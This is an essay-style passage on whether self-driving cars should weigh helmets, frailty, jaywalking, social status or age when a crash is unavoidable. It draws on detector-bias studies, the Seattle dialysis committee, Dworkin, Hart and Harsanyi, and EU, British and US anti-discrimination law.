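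Often the car doesn't need to recognize children. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has extended its stop sign, whoever gets off, so a robotaxi only has to respond to the bus. Even this has proved difficult. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations. Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the query raises doubts about whether Waymo's 2025 software recall worked.

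A car that approaches every occupied crossing slowly enough to stop for a fall doesn't need to account for toddlers falling more often than adults. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen on a San Francisco crossing in August 2026. Her father said that the car had nearly run her over, but Waymo said that it would not have hit her.

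### The helmet case

In a well-known example, a car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. If the helmeted rider would have a 20 per cent chance of dying in the crash and the other a 40 per cent chance, software that minimizes expected deaths would steer the car towards the helmeted rider.

With the minimizing software, 20 people die in 100 such crashes, all of them wearing helmets. If the car ignored helmets and was equally likely to be heading for either rider, 30 would die.

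The table shows one rider's risk of dying in such a crash, depending on what each rider wears. When both wear the same thing, the car hits one of them at random.

| | Other rider bareheaded | Other rider helmeted |
|---|---|---|
| Car ignores helmets, rider bareheaded | 20% | 20% |
| Car ignores helmets, rider helmeted | 10% | 10% |
| Car minimizes deaths, rider bareheaded | 20% | 0% |
| Car minimizes deaths, rider helmeted | 20% | 10% |

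Wearing a helmet halves a rider's risk of dying if the car ignores helmets. But if the car minimizes deaths, a helmet never lowers the rider's risk and sometimes raises it. With such a car, wearing a helmet next to a bareheaded rider would lower the wearer's risk only if the helmet more than halved the chance of dying in a crash.

A rule that spares the rider without a helmet is unlikely to make anyone stop wearing one. Very few motorcycle crashes involve a choice between two riders, and in all the others a helmet still protects its wearer. The better objection is that the rule is unfair, because it favors a rider who took no precaution over one who did.

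The ban probably doesn't protect a rider who wears a helmet, because wearing one is not a personal characteristic. The vulnerability clause could even be read as favouring a rider without one. A car can therefore comply with the ban and still treat people unfairly.

Steering towards the bareheaded rider instead would be worse, because it would kill 40 people in 100 crashes and make death the penalty for going without a helmet. It would also burden Sikhs who ride in a turban, as British law allows them to. Ignoring helmets would lead to ten more deaths per 100 crashes than the minimizing software, but such crashes are so rare that this seems acceptable in order to leave riders the protection they chose.

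The case of the frail pedestrian is different. In the earlier example, a collision kills a robust adult in 10 per cent of cases and a frail one in 30 per cent. If the car keeps its lane and is equally likely to be heading for either, the robust adult's risk of death is 5 per cent and the frail adult's is 15 per cent. A car that minimizes deaths always hits the robust adult, whose risk rises to 10 per cent. That is still below the 15 per cent the frail adult faced, and nobody loses the reward of a precaution, since being robust is largely luck. A car designed to make the two equally safe would hit the robust adult three times out of four, giving each a 7.5 per cent risk.

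Sparing a frail pedestrian is easier to defend as fair than sparing a rider without a helmet, but it is harder to reconcile with the law, because Rule 9 lists physical constitution among its features. A carmaker could respect both EU clauses by estimating harm from the speed and angle of the impact and from how people are travelling, and using the same figures for every pedestrian. Some people would die whom a car with perfect information could save. The car can still protect frail people by driving more slowly where there are pedestrians.

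### Jaywalking as conduct

Crossing on a red light is a behavior, so a car that takes it into account is not ranking people by who they are. The public is divided on whether cars should consider it. When Bigman and Gray let people answer that cars should ignore whether pedestrians are obeying the law, a bare majority still wanted cars to spare those who are.

The argument for taking jaywalking into account starts from who created the danger. A man steps out on red, and the car can miss him only by mounting the pavement, where a woman is waiting for the light to change. Swerving would harm her because of a danger that he could have avoided by waiting and that she did nothing to cause. Rule 9 leads to the same result, because it protects people who have no part in creating traffic risks.

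The argument is weaker when the car's brakes have failed, as in the Moral Machine. Had the brakes worked, a person crossing on green and a person crossing on red would both have been safe. The person crossing on red has broken a rule meant to keep pedestrians out of the way of cars, which is some reason to let him bear more of the risk, but he did not cause the emergency.

Halving the value of a jaywalker's life also raises a question of proportion. Software that does this will sometimes take the deadlier path to spare the person who obeyed the light, like the planner that counted the executive double. Where crossing on red is an offence, the penalty is usually a small fine, and a court can hear excuses first. It isn't an offence in Britain, so the same act could halve the value of someone's life in Berlin but not in London.

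Supporters could answer that lawfulness should only break ties, when both people face the same risk and the car will hit one of them anyway. This proposal is much more reasonable, because the number of deaths stays the same and the car is deciding who bears an unavoidable loss more than it is punishing the jaywalker.

But even a tie-breaker is hard to apply to children. A five-year-old who runs after a ball doesn't understand the danger, and under German civil law children under ten are not liable for damage they unintentionally cause in accidents with motor vehicles. If the car makes no exception for children, a neutral rule about traffic lights will disadvantage them most, which is indirect discrimination by age. If it does, it has to identify children and favour them, which the law forbids. People with dementia may also cross on red without understanding the risk, and a camera can't detect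 their condition.

A carmaker can keep the strongest part of the argument without judging anyone's guilt or age. The software can avoid steering onto a pavement towards people who are not in danger, and leave the traffic light out of any comparison between people already on the road. Under EU law, carmakers are also expected to allow for jaywalkers in ordinary driving. The law's definition of operational safety covers hazards from "reasonably foreseeable" errors by other road users, which surely include crossing on red.

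### People the car fails to see

All these rules depend on the car detecting everyone. Its pedestrian detector, the software that finds people in camera images, can miss some groups more often than others even if nobody programmed it to consider age or skin colour. A car that applies the same detector to everyone may therefore discriminate indirectly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. They counted a person as missed if the detector's box did not overlap enough with the box marking the person's actual position. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

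| Group | By day | At night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Darker-skinned | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |
| Lighter-skinned | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |

The skin tone figures come only from the American images, so they cannot be compared with the other rows. The night-time figure for children is based on only about 70 children, but the gap between children and adults appeared in all four datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that size is the main reason, since children take up less of the image and detectors have trouble with small objects.

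Even the more accurate detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults. Cascade R-CNN, which missed the fewest adults, missed 5.1 per cent of them and 26.6 per cent of children, about five times the rate. PRNet, which missed the most adults, missed 44.7 per cent of them and 61.3 per cent of children.

These misses could affect whom a car hits, even if its software gives every life the same weight, because its calculation of expected deaths leaves out anyone it hasn't detected. Suppose a child is in one lane and an adult in the other, and the detector misses each independently at the average rates. It detects only the adult in about 33 per cent of cases and only the child in about 13 per cent. A car that steers towards the lane that looks empty will then drive at an undetected child two and a half times as often as at an undetected adult.

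Real cars should do much better than this, because they capture many successive images of a person, and robotaxis such as Waymo's also use lidar and radar. But a child who is too small to detect in one image is probably still too small in the next, which limits the benefit of repeated images. A short delay also matters, because at 50 km/h a car that detects a child half a second later than it would an adult has travelled another seven metres.

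The evidence on skin colour is mixed. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes research in which two detectors, modern at the time, correctly recognized light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, though three of their eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. These results do not establish that such software generally overlooks darker-skinned people, whereas the evidence about children is strong.

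*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, looked at posture instead, testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, people standing with their legs together and people with straight arms. Misses from the side are particularly worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. A version of Cascade R-CNN again missed the fewest people, and this time it also had the smallest gaps between groups. Better detectors may therefore narrow some gaps while leaving the one between children and adults.

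A car can also treat people unequally after it has seen them. Human drivers do this too. In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer for drivers to give way. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, published in September 2026, took 3,157 descriptions of people about to cross and added a personal detail to each. The language model Qwen-3 stopped in 92 per cent of scenes when the description did not mention the pedestrian's sex, but in 61 per cent when the description called the pedestrian female. It stopped in about 10 per cent when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Most of the models tested were small and judged one scene at a time, so these rates don't measure how often cars on the road fail to stop.

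Removing personal details from a model's input might help, because on average the models chose to stop more often when given no information about who the pedestrian was. The model that wrote the original descriptions mentioned sex 258 times without being asked to, and the researchers deleted those mentions by hand.

That remedy would not fix a detector that misses children. Li and colleagues found the gap only because they had labelled who was a child. In the 2026 tests, GPT-4o refused to guess people's sex or ethnicity from images, so the researchers couldn't include it in that part of the audit. Carmakers should therefore keep features such as age, sex and ethnicity out of the software's choices but record them in the data they use to test it.

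The EU's ban does not clearly cover unequal detection, because a detector that overlooks a child isn't weighting anyone. The regulation does treat missed detections as a safety hazard. But the approval test that Ciuffo and colleagues quote compares the car's risk with that of human drivers overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, and does not require separate results for children. Suppose human drivers would kill 10 children and 90 adults on a given set of journeys, and automated cars 12 children and 30 adults. The cars would pass the overall comparison, with 42 deaths instead of 100, despite killing more children. The authorities would notice this only if they chose scenarios that involve children.

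The rules for automated parking, which the European Commission added in March 2026, cover size in more detail. A manufacturer must specify the smallest vulnerable road user that its car can detect, and the car must keep a safe distance based on that size. In tests, the car must stop for an object of that size in places such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. But the manufacturer chooses the size, so how well the test protects a toddler depends on the size it declares and the authority accepts.

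## Social status: preferences about what other people are worth

Someone who would spare the executive rather than the homeless man may think that executives simply matter more (esteem), that the executive's death would harm more people (usefulness), or that he has earned some priority by working hard (desert). We have to change the details of the case to find out which reason they have.

### Esteem, desert and usefulness

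Suppose the executive retired yesterday, inherited his company and has no family, so nobody depends on him and he did little to earn his position. Anyone who would still rather save him than the homeless man is favoring him out of esteem. The only reason they could give the homeless man is that he ranks lower, and he would dispute that.

Desert is a more respectable reason for sparing one person over another, but status is poor evidence of what someone deserves. People become homeless after a divorce, an illness or a childhood in care, and some executives owe much to their parents' money. Even if an executive has worked harder than most, that work doesn't entitle him to be rescued first. The Moral Machine's clearest test of desert was its criminal, whom visitors spared less often than the dog. But courts punish criminals for particular acts, after a hearing, and a burglar in prison has the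 same right to an ambulance as anyone else.

Usefulness is the best of the three reasons, and a doctor is the best example of it. Suppose a doctor prevents two deaths a year that none of her colleagues would have prevented, and her hospital would need six months to replace her. If the car hits her instead of the homeless man, a patient will also die before she is replaced. A programmer who wants to spare her can say that two deaths are worse than one, without claiming that her life is worth more than his.

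This argument seldom applies to executives, because a company can usually find a successor and its losses in the meantime are mostly financial. Many people of low status are harder to replace, such as the only night nurse in a care home or a man who looks after his disabled brother. Software that used status to estimate usefulness would often spare the less useful person.

Even a doctor's job title is not enough reason to spare her, because the car would also need evidence that patients will die without her. The clearest case is a doctor on her way to an emergency, which traffic law already covers. Drivers must give way to an ambulance with its siren on, but its crew has no priority when driving home after work. Similarly, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues recommended in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020 that front-line health workers get Covid treatment and vaccines first because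 other patients' survival depended on them, not because they were worthier.

A general rule favouring useful people would be much harder to defend. It would put people who are too ill or disabled to work last in every emergency, and they would know this in advance, so the rule would fail the condition of equal prior risk.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which real patients would get dialysis, partly by judging their value to society. Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine, had developed a plastic tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so nurses could connect the patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. People whose kidneys had failed could now live for years instead of dying within weeks. But the new dialysis centre had only three beds. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* reports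 that there were 60 patients for 12 places.

The local medical society appointed seven people to choose among the candidates: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They worked unpaid and anonymously, and knew the candidates only by number. Doctors had already ruled out medically unsuitable candidates and had advised the committee to reject children and people over 45. The members listed factors to consider, including income, net worth, education, occupation, future potential, dependants and emotional stability. At a later meeting they decided to accept only residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped pay for the research.

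The journalist Shana Alexander (1962), writing in Life magazine, reconstructed one of the committee's discussions from the members' memories. They had two places and five candidates. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, and took this as a sign of character. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

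One rejected candidate was a woman from Walla Walla, on the other side of the state. She would have had to move to Seattle for treatment, and her husband couldn't afford it. Living near the machine was medically necessary, but requiring it indirectly discriminated against poor families.

Wealth did not always help a candidate. The members worried about who would support the families of the patients they turned down. The state official objected that this concern penalized people who had provided for their children. Alexander joked that a future candidate should have many children and throw away all his money.

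The members also disagreed about which qualities should count. The lawyer thought a man's contribution to society should decide, but doubted that he would put a great composer ahead of a woman with six children. The labour leader said jobs, education and wealth meant nothing to him, though he wanted a patient to have some religion. All seven members were conscientious and had written files and time to talk, whereas a car would have to choose in less than a second from a camera image.

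Critics attacked the committee's idea of a good citizen. In the UCLA Law Review in 1968, the physician David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier described its work as "the bourgeoisie sparing the bourgeoisie" and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Willem Kolff, who invented the artificial kidney, opposed such committees because they based decisions on patients' "social status and success", according to Transonic's *Documentary Who Shall Live Sets Healthcare Reform in Motion*. He recalled a suggestion at his own clinic that he keep a machine ready in case a banker needed one.

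The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended the use of social worth in 1969, arguing that a society that invests a scarce treatment in someone may consider what that person is likely to contribute in return. The theologian Paul Ramsey and the ethicist James Childress preferred a lottery or a queue, which would not require anyone to judge a stranger's worth. The Seattle committee had seriously discussed drawing straws at its first meeting, and its surgeon had almost voted for it.

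New funding ended the Seattle committee's work before the argument over social worth was settled. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with kidney failure, so almost nobody had to be turned away. But the rejection of social worth has lasted even where someone still has to choose between patients. Kidneys for transplant are still scarce, and under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors should not allocate scarce treatment by social worth.

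### Dworkin's argument, step by step

The Seattle members used their own judgement, but a carmaker with the Moral Machine's data could say that it was using everyone's, and that ignoring millions of answers would be undemocratic. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered this kind of argument in *The DeFunis Case*, an essay published in The New York Review of Books in February 1976.

Dworkin was writing about law schools. In 1945 the University of Texas had rejected a Black applicant, Heman Sweatt, because of his race. Most Texans at the time probably wanted segregation, and Dworkin asked why satisfying them would not have been a good enough reason for it. His answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of preference. A *personal preference* is about what I get myself, such as a place at law school. An *external preference* is about what other people get. His argument can be set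 out in five steps:

1. A count of preferences is fair only if it gives each person's interests the same weight, whatever others think of that person.
2. An external preference that someone should get less because he matters less adds weight against him, although nobody needs anything that he would have got.
3. If officials count such preferences, his chances depend on other people's esteem, so the officials are not showing him equal concern.
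4. Officials often cannot separate these preferences from the rest, because prejudice also shapes what people want for themselves.
5. He therefore needs a right that blocks the outcomes such a count would produce.

To illustrate the second and third steps, suppose that the executive and the homeless man each want to live with a strength of 10. A hundred other people have nothing at stake. Seventy of them don't mind which man survives, and thirty prefer the executive, each with a strength of 1, because they think more highly of him. The two men's own preferences tie. When officials add the preferences of the thirty, the executive wins by 40 to 10, and the homeless man dies because strangers think less highly of him.

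In a similar example from Dworkin, people who are not ill want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a Black patient who needs it more. If officials count that preference, the medicine goes to the patient who needs it less.

Equal concern does not always mean equal shares. Dworkin imagines a parent with two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable, and only one dose of a drug. Tossing a coin would give the children the same chance but would not show them equal concern. The argument therefore rules out treating anyone as less important, but it doesn't require a car to draw lots between one person and five.

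The argument also explains why the case for sparing the doctor is stronger than the case for sparing the executive. Dworkin says a law school may prefer clever applicants because clever lawyers serve their clients better, not because the public admires cleverness. A programmer can likewise defend sparing the doctor by pointing to what her patients want for themselves, whether or not anyone thinks highly of her.

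But usefulness can depend on prejudice. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced admissions committee in Texas that rejects Black applicants because law firms would lose clients if they hired Black lawyers. White lawyers are more useful to those firms only because the clients are prejudiced. Similarly, if employers refuse to hire anyone without an address, homeless people will contribute less to the economy. A program that scored people by their economic contribution would then penalize homeless people for the employers' prejudice.

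### Harsanyi on ill will

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude fewer preferences. He was a utilitarian who thought that a good policy satisfies people's preferences as far as possible, but he left out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He still counted the other preferences of people who had these feelings. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argued that we take other people's wishes into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

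Harsanyi's rule excludes contempt for the homeless but not admiration for executives. Suppose that ten of the thirty people in the example despise homeless people and the other twenty simply admire executives. The rule removes the ten hostile preferences, but the executive still wins by 30 to 10. When only one of two people can live, admiring one does the other as much harm as despising him. Dworkin's rule removes all thirty preferences and restores the tie.

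Harsanyi proposed another filter, which helps a little. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argues that ethics should go by informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. This would exclude a preference for saving the executive that rests on the mistaken belief that he has four children, but it would still count the preference of someone who knows the facts and admires executives.

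Like Dworkin, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, responding to Harsanyi, would ignore all concern for others' welfare, whether kind or malicious. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses such proposals under the heading "laundering preferences". Excluding both kinds of concern is simpler and protects the homeless man better, but it also excludes many preferences that seem harmless or good.

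### Hart's and Ely's objections

Michael Winger, a reader of The New York Review of Books, spotted this problem within months. He wrote that support for welfare programmes and charity also depends on external preferences, and asked what Dworkin would do about those. Dworkin replied there that he had nothing against external preferences as such, and that nobody could be a liberal without some, but that their popularity cannot justify a policy. In his view, a welfare programme is justified if it meets the needs of the people it helps or if it is fair, and would be just as justified if most voters hated it.

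H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's predecessor as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, challenged his argument in the 1979 essay *Between Utility and Rights*, reprinted in *Rights* (Nino 1992). Dworkin had called counting benevolent preferences a form of double counting, because a swimmer who wants a new pool benefits from both his own preference and a non-swimmer's support. Hart answered that each person is counted once, and that ignoring the non-swimmer would be undercounting. He pointed to the 1967 law that legalized sex between men in England. The votes of heterosexual liberals with nothing to gain may well have tipped the balance, and he could not see how that treated anyone unfairly.

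Hart is right that nobody is counted twice. Each of the thirty people who favour the executive has only one vote, so counting their preferences must be wrong for some other reason.

Dworkin thought that outvoting people in this way implies that they are inferior. Hart replied that the message may only be "You and your supporters are too few", and that a minority that loses today can persuade others and win later. His reply fits a vote about a swimming pool well but fits the homeless man badly, because the thirty think he matters less and have no rival plan that he could argue against. He also can't try to change their minds after the car has hit him.

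Hart allowed for this answer. He wrote that if such preferences are at fault, the fault lies in their content, because they deny people liberty or respect, and not in the fact that they concern other people. A preference for executives as such has this fault. Hart's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to Dworkin's general theory than to its application to social status.

Hart also objects that people who are denied religious or sexual freedom suffer mainly from losing that freedom, and less from the fact that others still have it. A tyrant who took it away from everybody would only make things worse. A crash is different because one of the two men will die whatever the car does. The homeless man can't reasonably demand that both survive, but he can complain on grounds of equality about how the software chose between them.

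Hart's most damaging point is that Dworkin's argument gives people rights only as long as others are prejudiced against them. If everyone stopped looking down on the homeless, their right would disappear. Dworkin had said that this was only one possible ground for rights, but Rolf Sartorius (1981), in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, also complained that Dworkin stayed too close to utilitarianism to take rights seriously enough. The German commission's argument from dignity avoids this weakness, because it would protect the homeless man even if no survey had found a preference against him.

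John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, examined the distinction in the Duke Law Journal (1983). He too objected that benevolent preferences are external. People who vote for foreign aid or laws against cruelty to animals mostly want nothing for themselves, and a legislature that ignored such preferences would ignore much of what voters care about. In the book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), Ely had proposed a narrower test, in which courts would look for laws that result from hostility towards a group or from stereotypes that flatter the lawmakers' own group.

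Ely did not think most laws that disadvantage the poor fail this test, because legislators who refuse to fund a benefit are usually trying to keep taxes down. A programmer who counts the executive double can't give that reason, since the extra weight saves no public money. Hostility and flattering stereotypes therefore become much more likely explanations.

The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy also notes doubt about whether anyone can clearly separate personal from external preferences. If I want doctors spared because I may need one, my preference is personal. If I want them spared because other people may need one, it is external, although the reason is just as good. Dworkin can accept this because those people's own wish to be treated already counts. A preference for sparing executives simply because I admire them has no comparable support.

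### Dworkin's second defence

Dworkin later rebuilt his argument without the idea that someone's vote counts twice. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), its final form is in his essay *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?* There he imagines a town where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count for more than anyone else's. Utilitarians count preferences because they believe everybody matters equally. If they give Sarah extra weight because her admirers want it, they act on a view that contradicts their own theory. They would do the same if they gave weight to a Nazi's preference that Jews should get less because they are Jews.

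The 1994 article questions whether this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won the count, it would be only because acting on it satisfied the most people, not because the Nazi was right about who matters. A utilitarian could consistently accept the result while rejecting the Nazi's theory.

That may save the utilitarian from contradiction, but the homeless man would still die because other people rank him below the executive, even though the officials who counted their answers disagree in private. For a preference about status, I would put more weight on this unfairness than on whether the theory contradicts itself.

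### Does inequality discredit the preference?

Visitors to the Moral Machine from more unequal countries tended to favour executives more. Even if living with inequality led them to look down on the poor, the cause of their preference doesn't show that it is wrong. People in countries with frequent earthquakes, for example, probably care more about building rules, and they are right to.

Inequality might give people a good reason to save an executive. In a country with few public benefits, one large salary may support a dozen relatives, so the executive's death would do more harm than it would in Denmark. The Moral Machine did not tell visitors whether the characters had dependants, but researchers could test this explanation by telling respondents that neither man has any. If the preference disappeared, the executive's usefulness to his relatives would explain it, but if it stayed as strong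 as before in the most unequal countries, deference to wealth would be a more likely explanation.

Poorer visitors also favoured executives, but the economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people who are badly off adjust their wishes to what they can expect, so their agreement is weak evidence that an arrangement is fair. Harsanyi thought that we pick up many preferences unconsciously, through rewards and by following other people's example. He considered this learning useful most of the time, so having learned a preference this way is a reason to examine it rather than reject it.

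The correlation therefore makes the preference suspect but doesn't refute it. It matters more as a guide to what would happen if carmakers programmed cars to follow local opinion. Homeless people would be at the greatest disadvantage in the countries where the gap between rich and poor is already widest. That would be a reason not to use such software even if every respondent's motives were innocent.

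### Social status in anti-discrimination law

Lawmakers have been much less consistent about status than about race or sex. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on an open-ended list of grounds that includes social origin, property and birth. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the same three and adds "other status".

A ban on discrimination by social origin might not cover a program that used only people's current status, since a homeless man may come from a rich family. "Property" fits the case better, and "other status" can cover what it misses. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *RJM* that being homeless counts as a status under Article 14. The government had stopped a disability payment to the man who brought the case because he had nowhere to live. He still lost, because the judges found that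 the government had sufficient reasons for the policy.

Britain's main anti-discrimination statute, the Equality Act 2010, protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, but not class or wealth. The act also contains a duty for public bodies to consider how they can reduce the effects of socio-economic disadvantage. Scotland brought that duty into force in 2018 and Wales in 2021, while UK governments left it unused in England for more than a decade. The duty doesn't apply to private carmakers.

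American law protects status least. In *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas school funding system that left poor districts with less money, and declined to treat poverty like race. A law that disadvantages poor people normally needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The court has been stricter where wealth affects a basic right, and in 1966 it struck down a tax on voting in state elections. It might well be strict about a statute that ranked lives by wealth. But the constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds only governments, so a company that programmed such a ranking on its own initiative would not violate it.

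| Law | Grounds that could cover status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Social origin, property, birth | Binds EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law |
| European Convention, Article 14 | Social origin, property, birth, "other status" | Works only in combination with another Convention right |
| British Equality Act 2010 | None | Closed list of nine characteristics |
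| US Constitution | None named | Binds governments, and poverty alone rarely triggers strict review |

Some national and state laws do forbid discrimination based on social or economic status. France has forbidden discrimination based on economic vulnerability since 2016. Berlin's 2020 act forbids the city's public authorities to discriminate based on social status, which Germany's general equal treatment act does not mention. Rhode Island's 2012 bill of rights for homeless people entitles them to equal treatment by state and local agencies.

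Lawmakers have an understandable reason to leave wealth out of general anti-discrimination law. Every shop that charges a price treats people differently according to what they can pay, so a ban would need many exceptions. That reason doesn't apply to a car choosing between two pedestrians, because it isn't selling them anything. The EU's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics can therefore protect a homeless man in a crash without changing the price he pays for a room.

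## Age: prejudice or fair distribution of years of life

A rule that spares executives benefits some people at the expense of others, whereas a rule that spares the young mostly helps people early in life and disadvantages the same people later, because everyone who is old was once young. Survey respondents are also less willing to ignore age than any other personal feature.

Suppose the two people in front of the car are women aged 20 and 70. Both are healthy and would otherwise live to 80, so the younger woman would lose 60 years of life and the older woman 10. Someone who would spare the younger woman may think less of old people, in which case the preference is no better than the preference for executives. But philosophers and health economists have also defended sparing the younger person as a fair way to distribute years of life.

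### Years left and years lived

The simplest defence of sparing the younger woman is that it preserves six times as much life. This argument becomes awkward when the groups differ in size. In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) supposes that everyone can expect to live to 70. Saving one 15-year-old then preserves 55 years and saving two 45-year-olds preserves 50, so a car that maximized years of life would kill the two. Counting years can also favour tiny benefits. A drug that gives 121,000 people one more month each produces slightly more life than a drug that gives 1,000 people ten more years each.

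The *fair innings* argument bases priority on how long people have already lived. Harris set a fair innings at 70 years. Anyone who dies sooner has missed out on a reasonable share of life. Years beyond 70 are a bonus, which others may cut short if that is the only way to help someone else reach 70. Everyone under 70 has an equal claim. The 20-year-old therefore has priority over the 70-year-old but not over a 50-year-old.

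In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) described the same idea as a feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, and that people who get more are "living on borrowed time". He thought age at death measured this only roughly, because someone who was ill for most of their 70 years has had less health than someone who was well. He concluded that fairness between generations requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

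The two arguments can favour different people. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of poor health as less than a healthy one. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) explains that maximizing QALYs means saving the older patient whenever they would gain more, whereas the fair innings argument never favours the older patient. If the 20-year-old had an illness that would kill her within a year, saving the 70-year-old would preserve nine more years of life than saving her would. A car that can detect only their ages would still spare the 20-year-old, so it would maximize years of life only on average.

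### Planning one whole life

In *Justice between Age Groups*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (1983) asked how one person would spread a fixed amount of health care over their own life. A prudent planner might reserve expensive life-extending treatment for their younger years, to give themselves the best chance of reaching a normal age. They could then spend the savings on better support in old age and accept that their old age might be slightly shorter.

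He compared two ways to ration costly life-extending treatments such as dialysis and bypass surgery. Scheme A denies them to everyone over 70, which leaves enough money to offer all of them to everyone else. Scheme B ignores age, so it can afford only one of these treatments, or several if a lottery decides who gets them. Scheme B lowers younger people's chances of living to 70, even though it looks fairer because it doesn't use age as a criterion.

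Daniels argued that a criterion such as Scheme A's "operates within a life and not between lives". The people it turns away at 75 are the same people it favoured at 35. A hospital rule that turned away Black patients would never favour them at any age. He did not think that this excuses every distinction by age. A landlord who refuses elderly tenants is relying on a false stereotype, and no one planning sensibly for a whole life would choose to be refused a flat at 70.

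*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sets out the best-known proposal for putting such ideas into practice, the *complete lives system*. The system gives priority to the young, to patients with a better prognosis and to saving the most lives, with a lottery between roughly equal candidates. In public health emergencies it also favours people who can help to save others. People between about 15 and 40 have the best chance of treatment, while infants and the very old have the worst.

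Persad and colleagues rank infants low because babies have not yet formed plans or received years of care and schooling. They think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a two-month-old, although the baby has had less life. They count the upbringing that people of a given age were entitled to, whether or not they got it, so a poor teenager ranks equally with a rich one. Visitors to the Moral Machine, by contrast, spared the baby more readily than any other character.

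The table shows whom each approach would spare if healthy people live to 80 and a fair innings is 70 years.

| Choice | Most years saved | Fair innings | Complete lives system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old or healthy 70-year-old | The 20-year-old | The 20-year-old | The 20-year-old |
| 20-year-old with a year to live or healthy 70-year-old | The 70-year-old | The 20-year-old | Unclear, since age and prognosis conflict |
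| 30-year-old or 40-year-old | The 30-year-old | Coin toss | Lottery |
| Baby or 20-year-old | The baby | Coin toss | The 20-year-old |

The approaches agree only on the first choice, so a programmer who wanted cars to favour the young would still have to decide which approach to follow. The popular preference for "the young" isn't specific enough to determine that decision.

The complete lives system also suits hospitals better than cars. Persad and colleagues designed it for things that are always scarce, such as donor organs, and thought it premature to apply it to health care as a whole. A car has to estimate a person's age from a camera image, while hospital staff can check it quickly from identity documents, which they count as one of the system's advantages.

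### Two dilemmas in one life

A simple calculation shows why a prudent planner might want cars to spare the young. Suppose that everyone has a small chance p of facing one such dilemma when they are young, with 60 years to lose, and the same chance of facing one when they are old, with 10 years to lose. Each time, the other potential victim belongs to the other age group. The expected loss over a whole life is:

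Coin toss: (p × ½ × 60) + (p × ½ × 10) = 35p years

Sparing the young: (p × 0 × 60) + (p × 1 × 10) = 10p years

If p were 1 in 100,000, the coin toss would shorten each person's life expectancy by about three hours, and sparing the young would shorten it by 53 minutes. One person dies in each dilemma under either rule, but sparing the young moves the risk to later in life, when people have fewer years left to lose.

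A rule that spares women does not have this effect. If each dilemma involves a man and a woman of the same age, women lose nothing and men lose 60p + 10p = 70p. The average loss is still 35p, so the rule moves the loss from women to men without saving any years of life.

Not everyone benefits from sparing the young, however. People who are already old when the rule begins would lose 5p from then on under a coin toss, but they lose 10p under the new rule. They are in the opposite position to the first pensioners in a new state pension scheme, who collect without having paid in. Later generations avoid this loss because the rule protects them first, while they are young.

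People who will die young anyway gain very little from sparing the young. Compared with a coin toss, it saves a 20-year-old with one year to live an average of 0.5p years, while someone with a normal lifespan saves 25p years. A child who dies of an illness before ever facing such a dilemma gains nothing.

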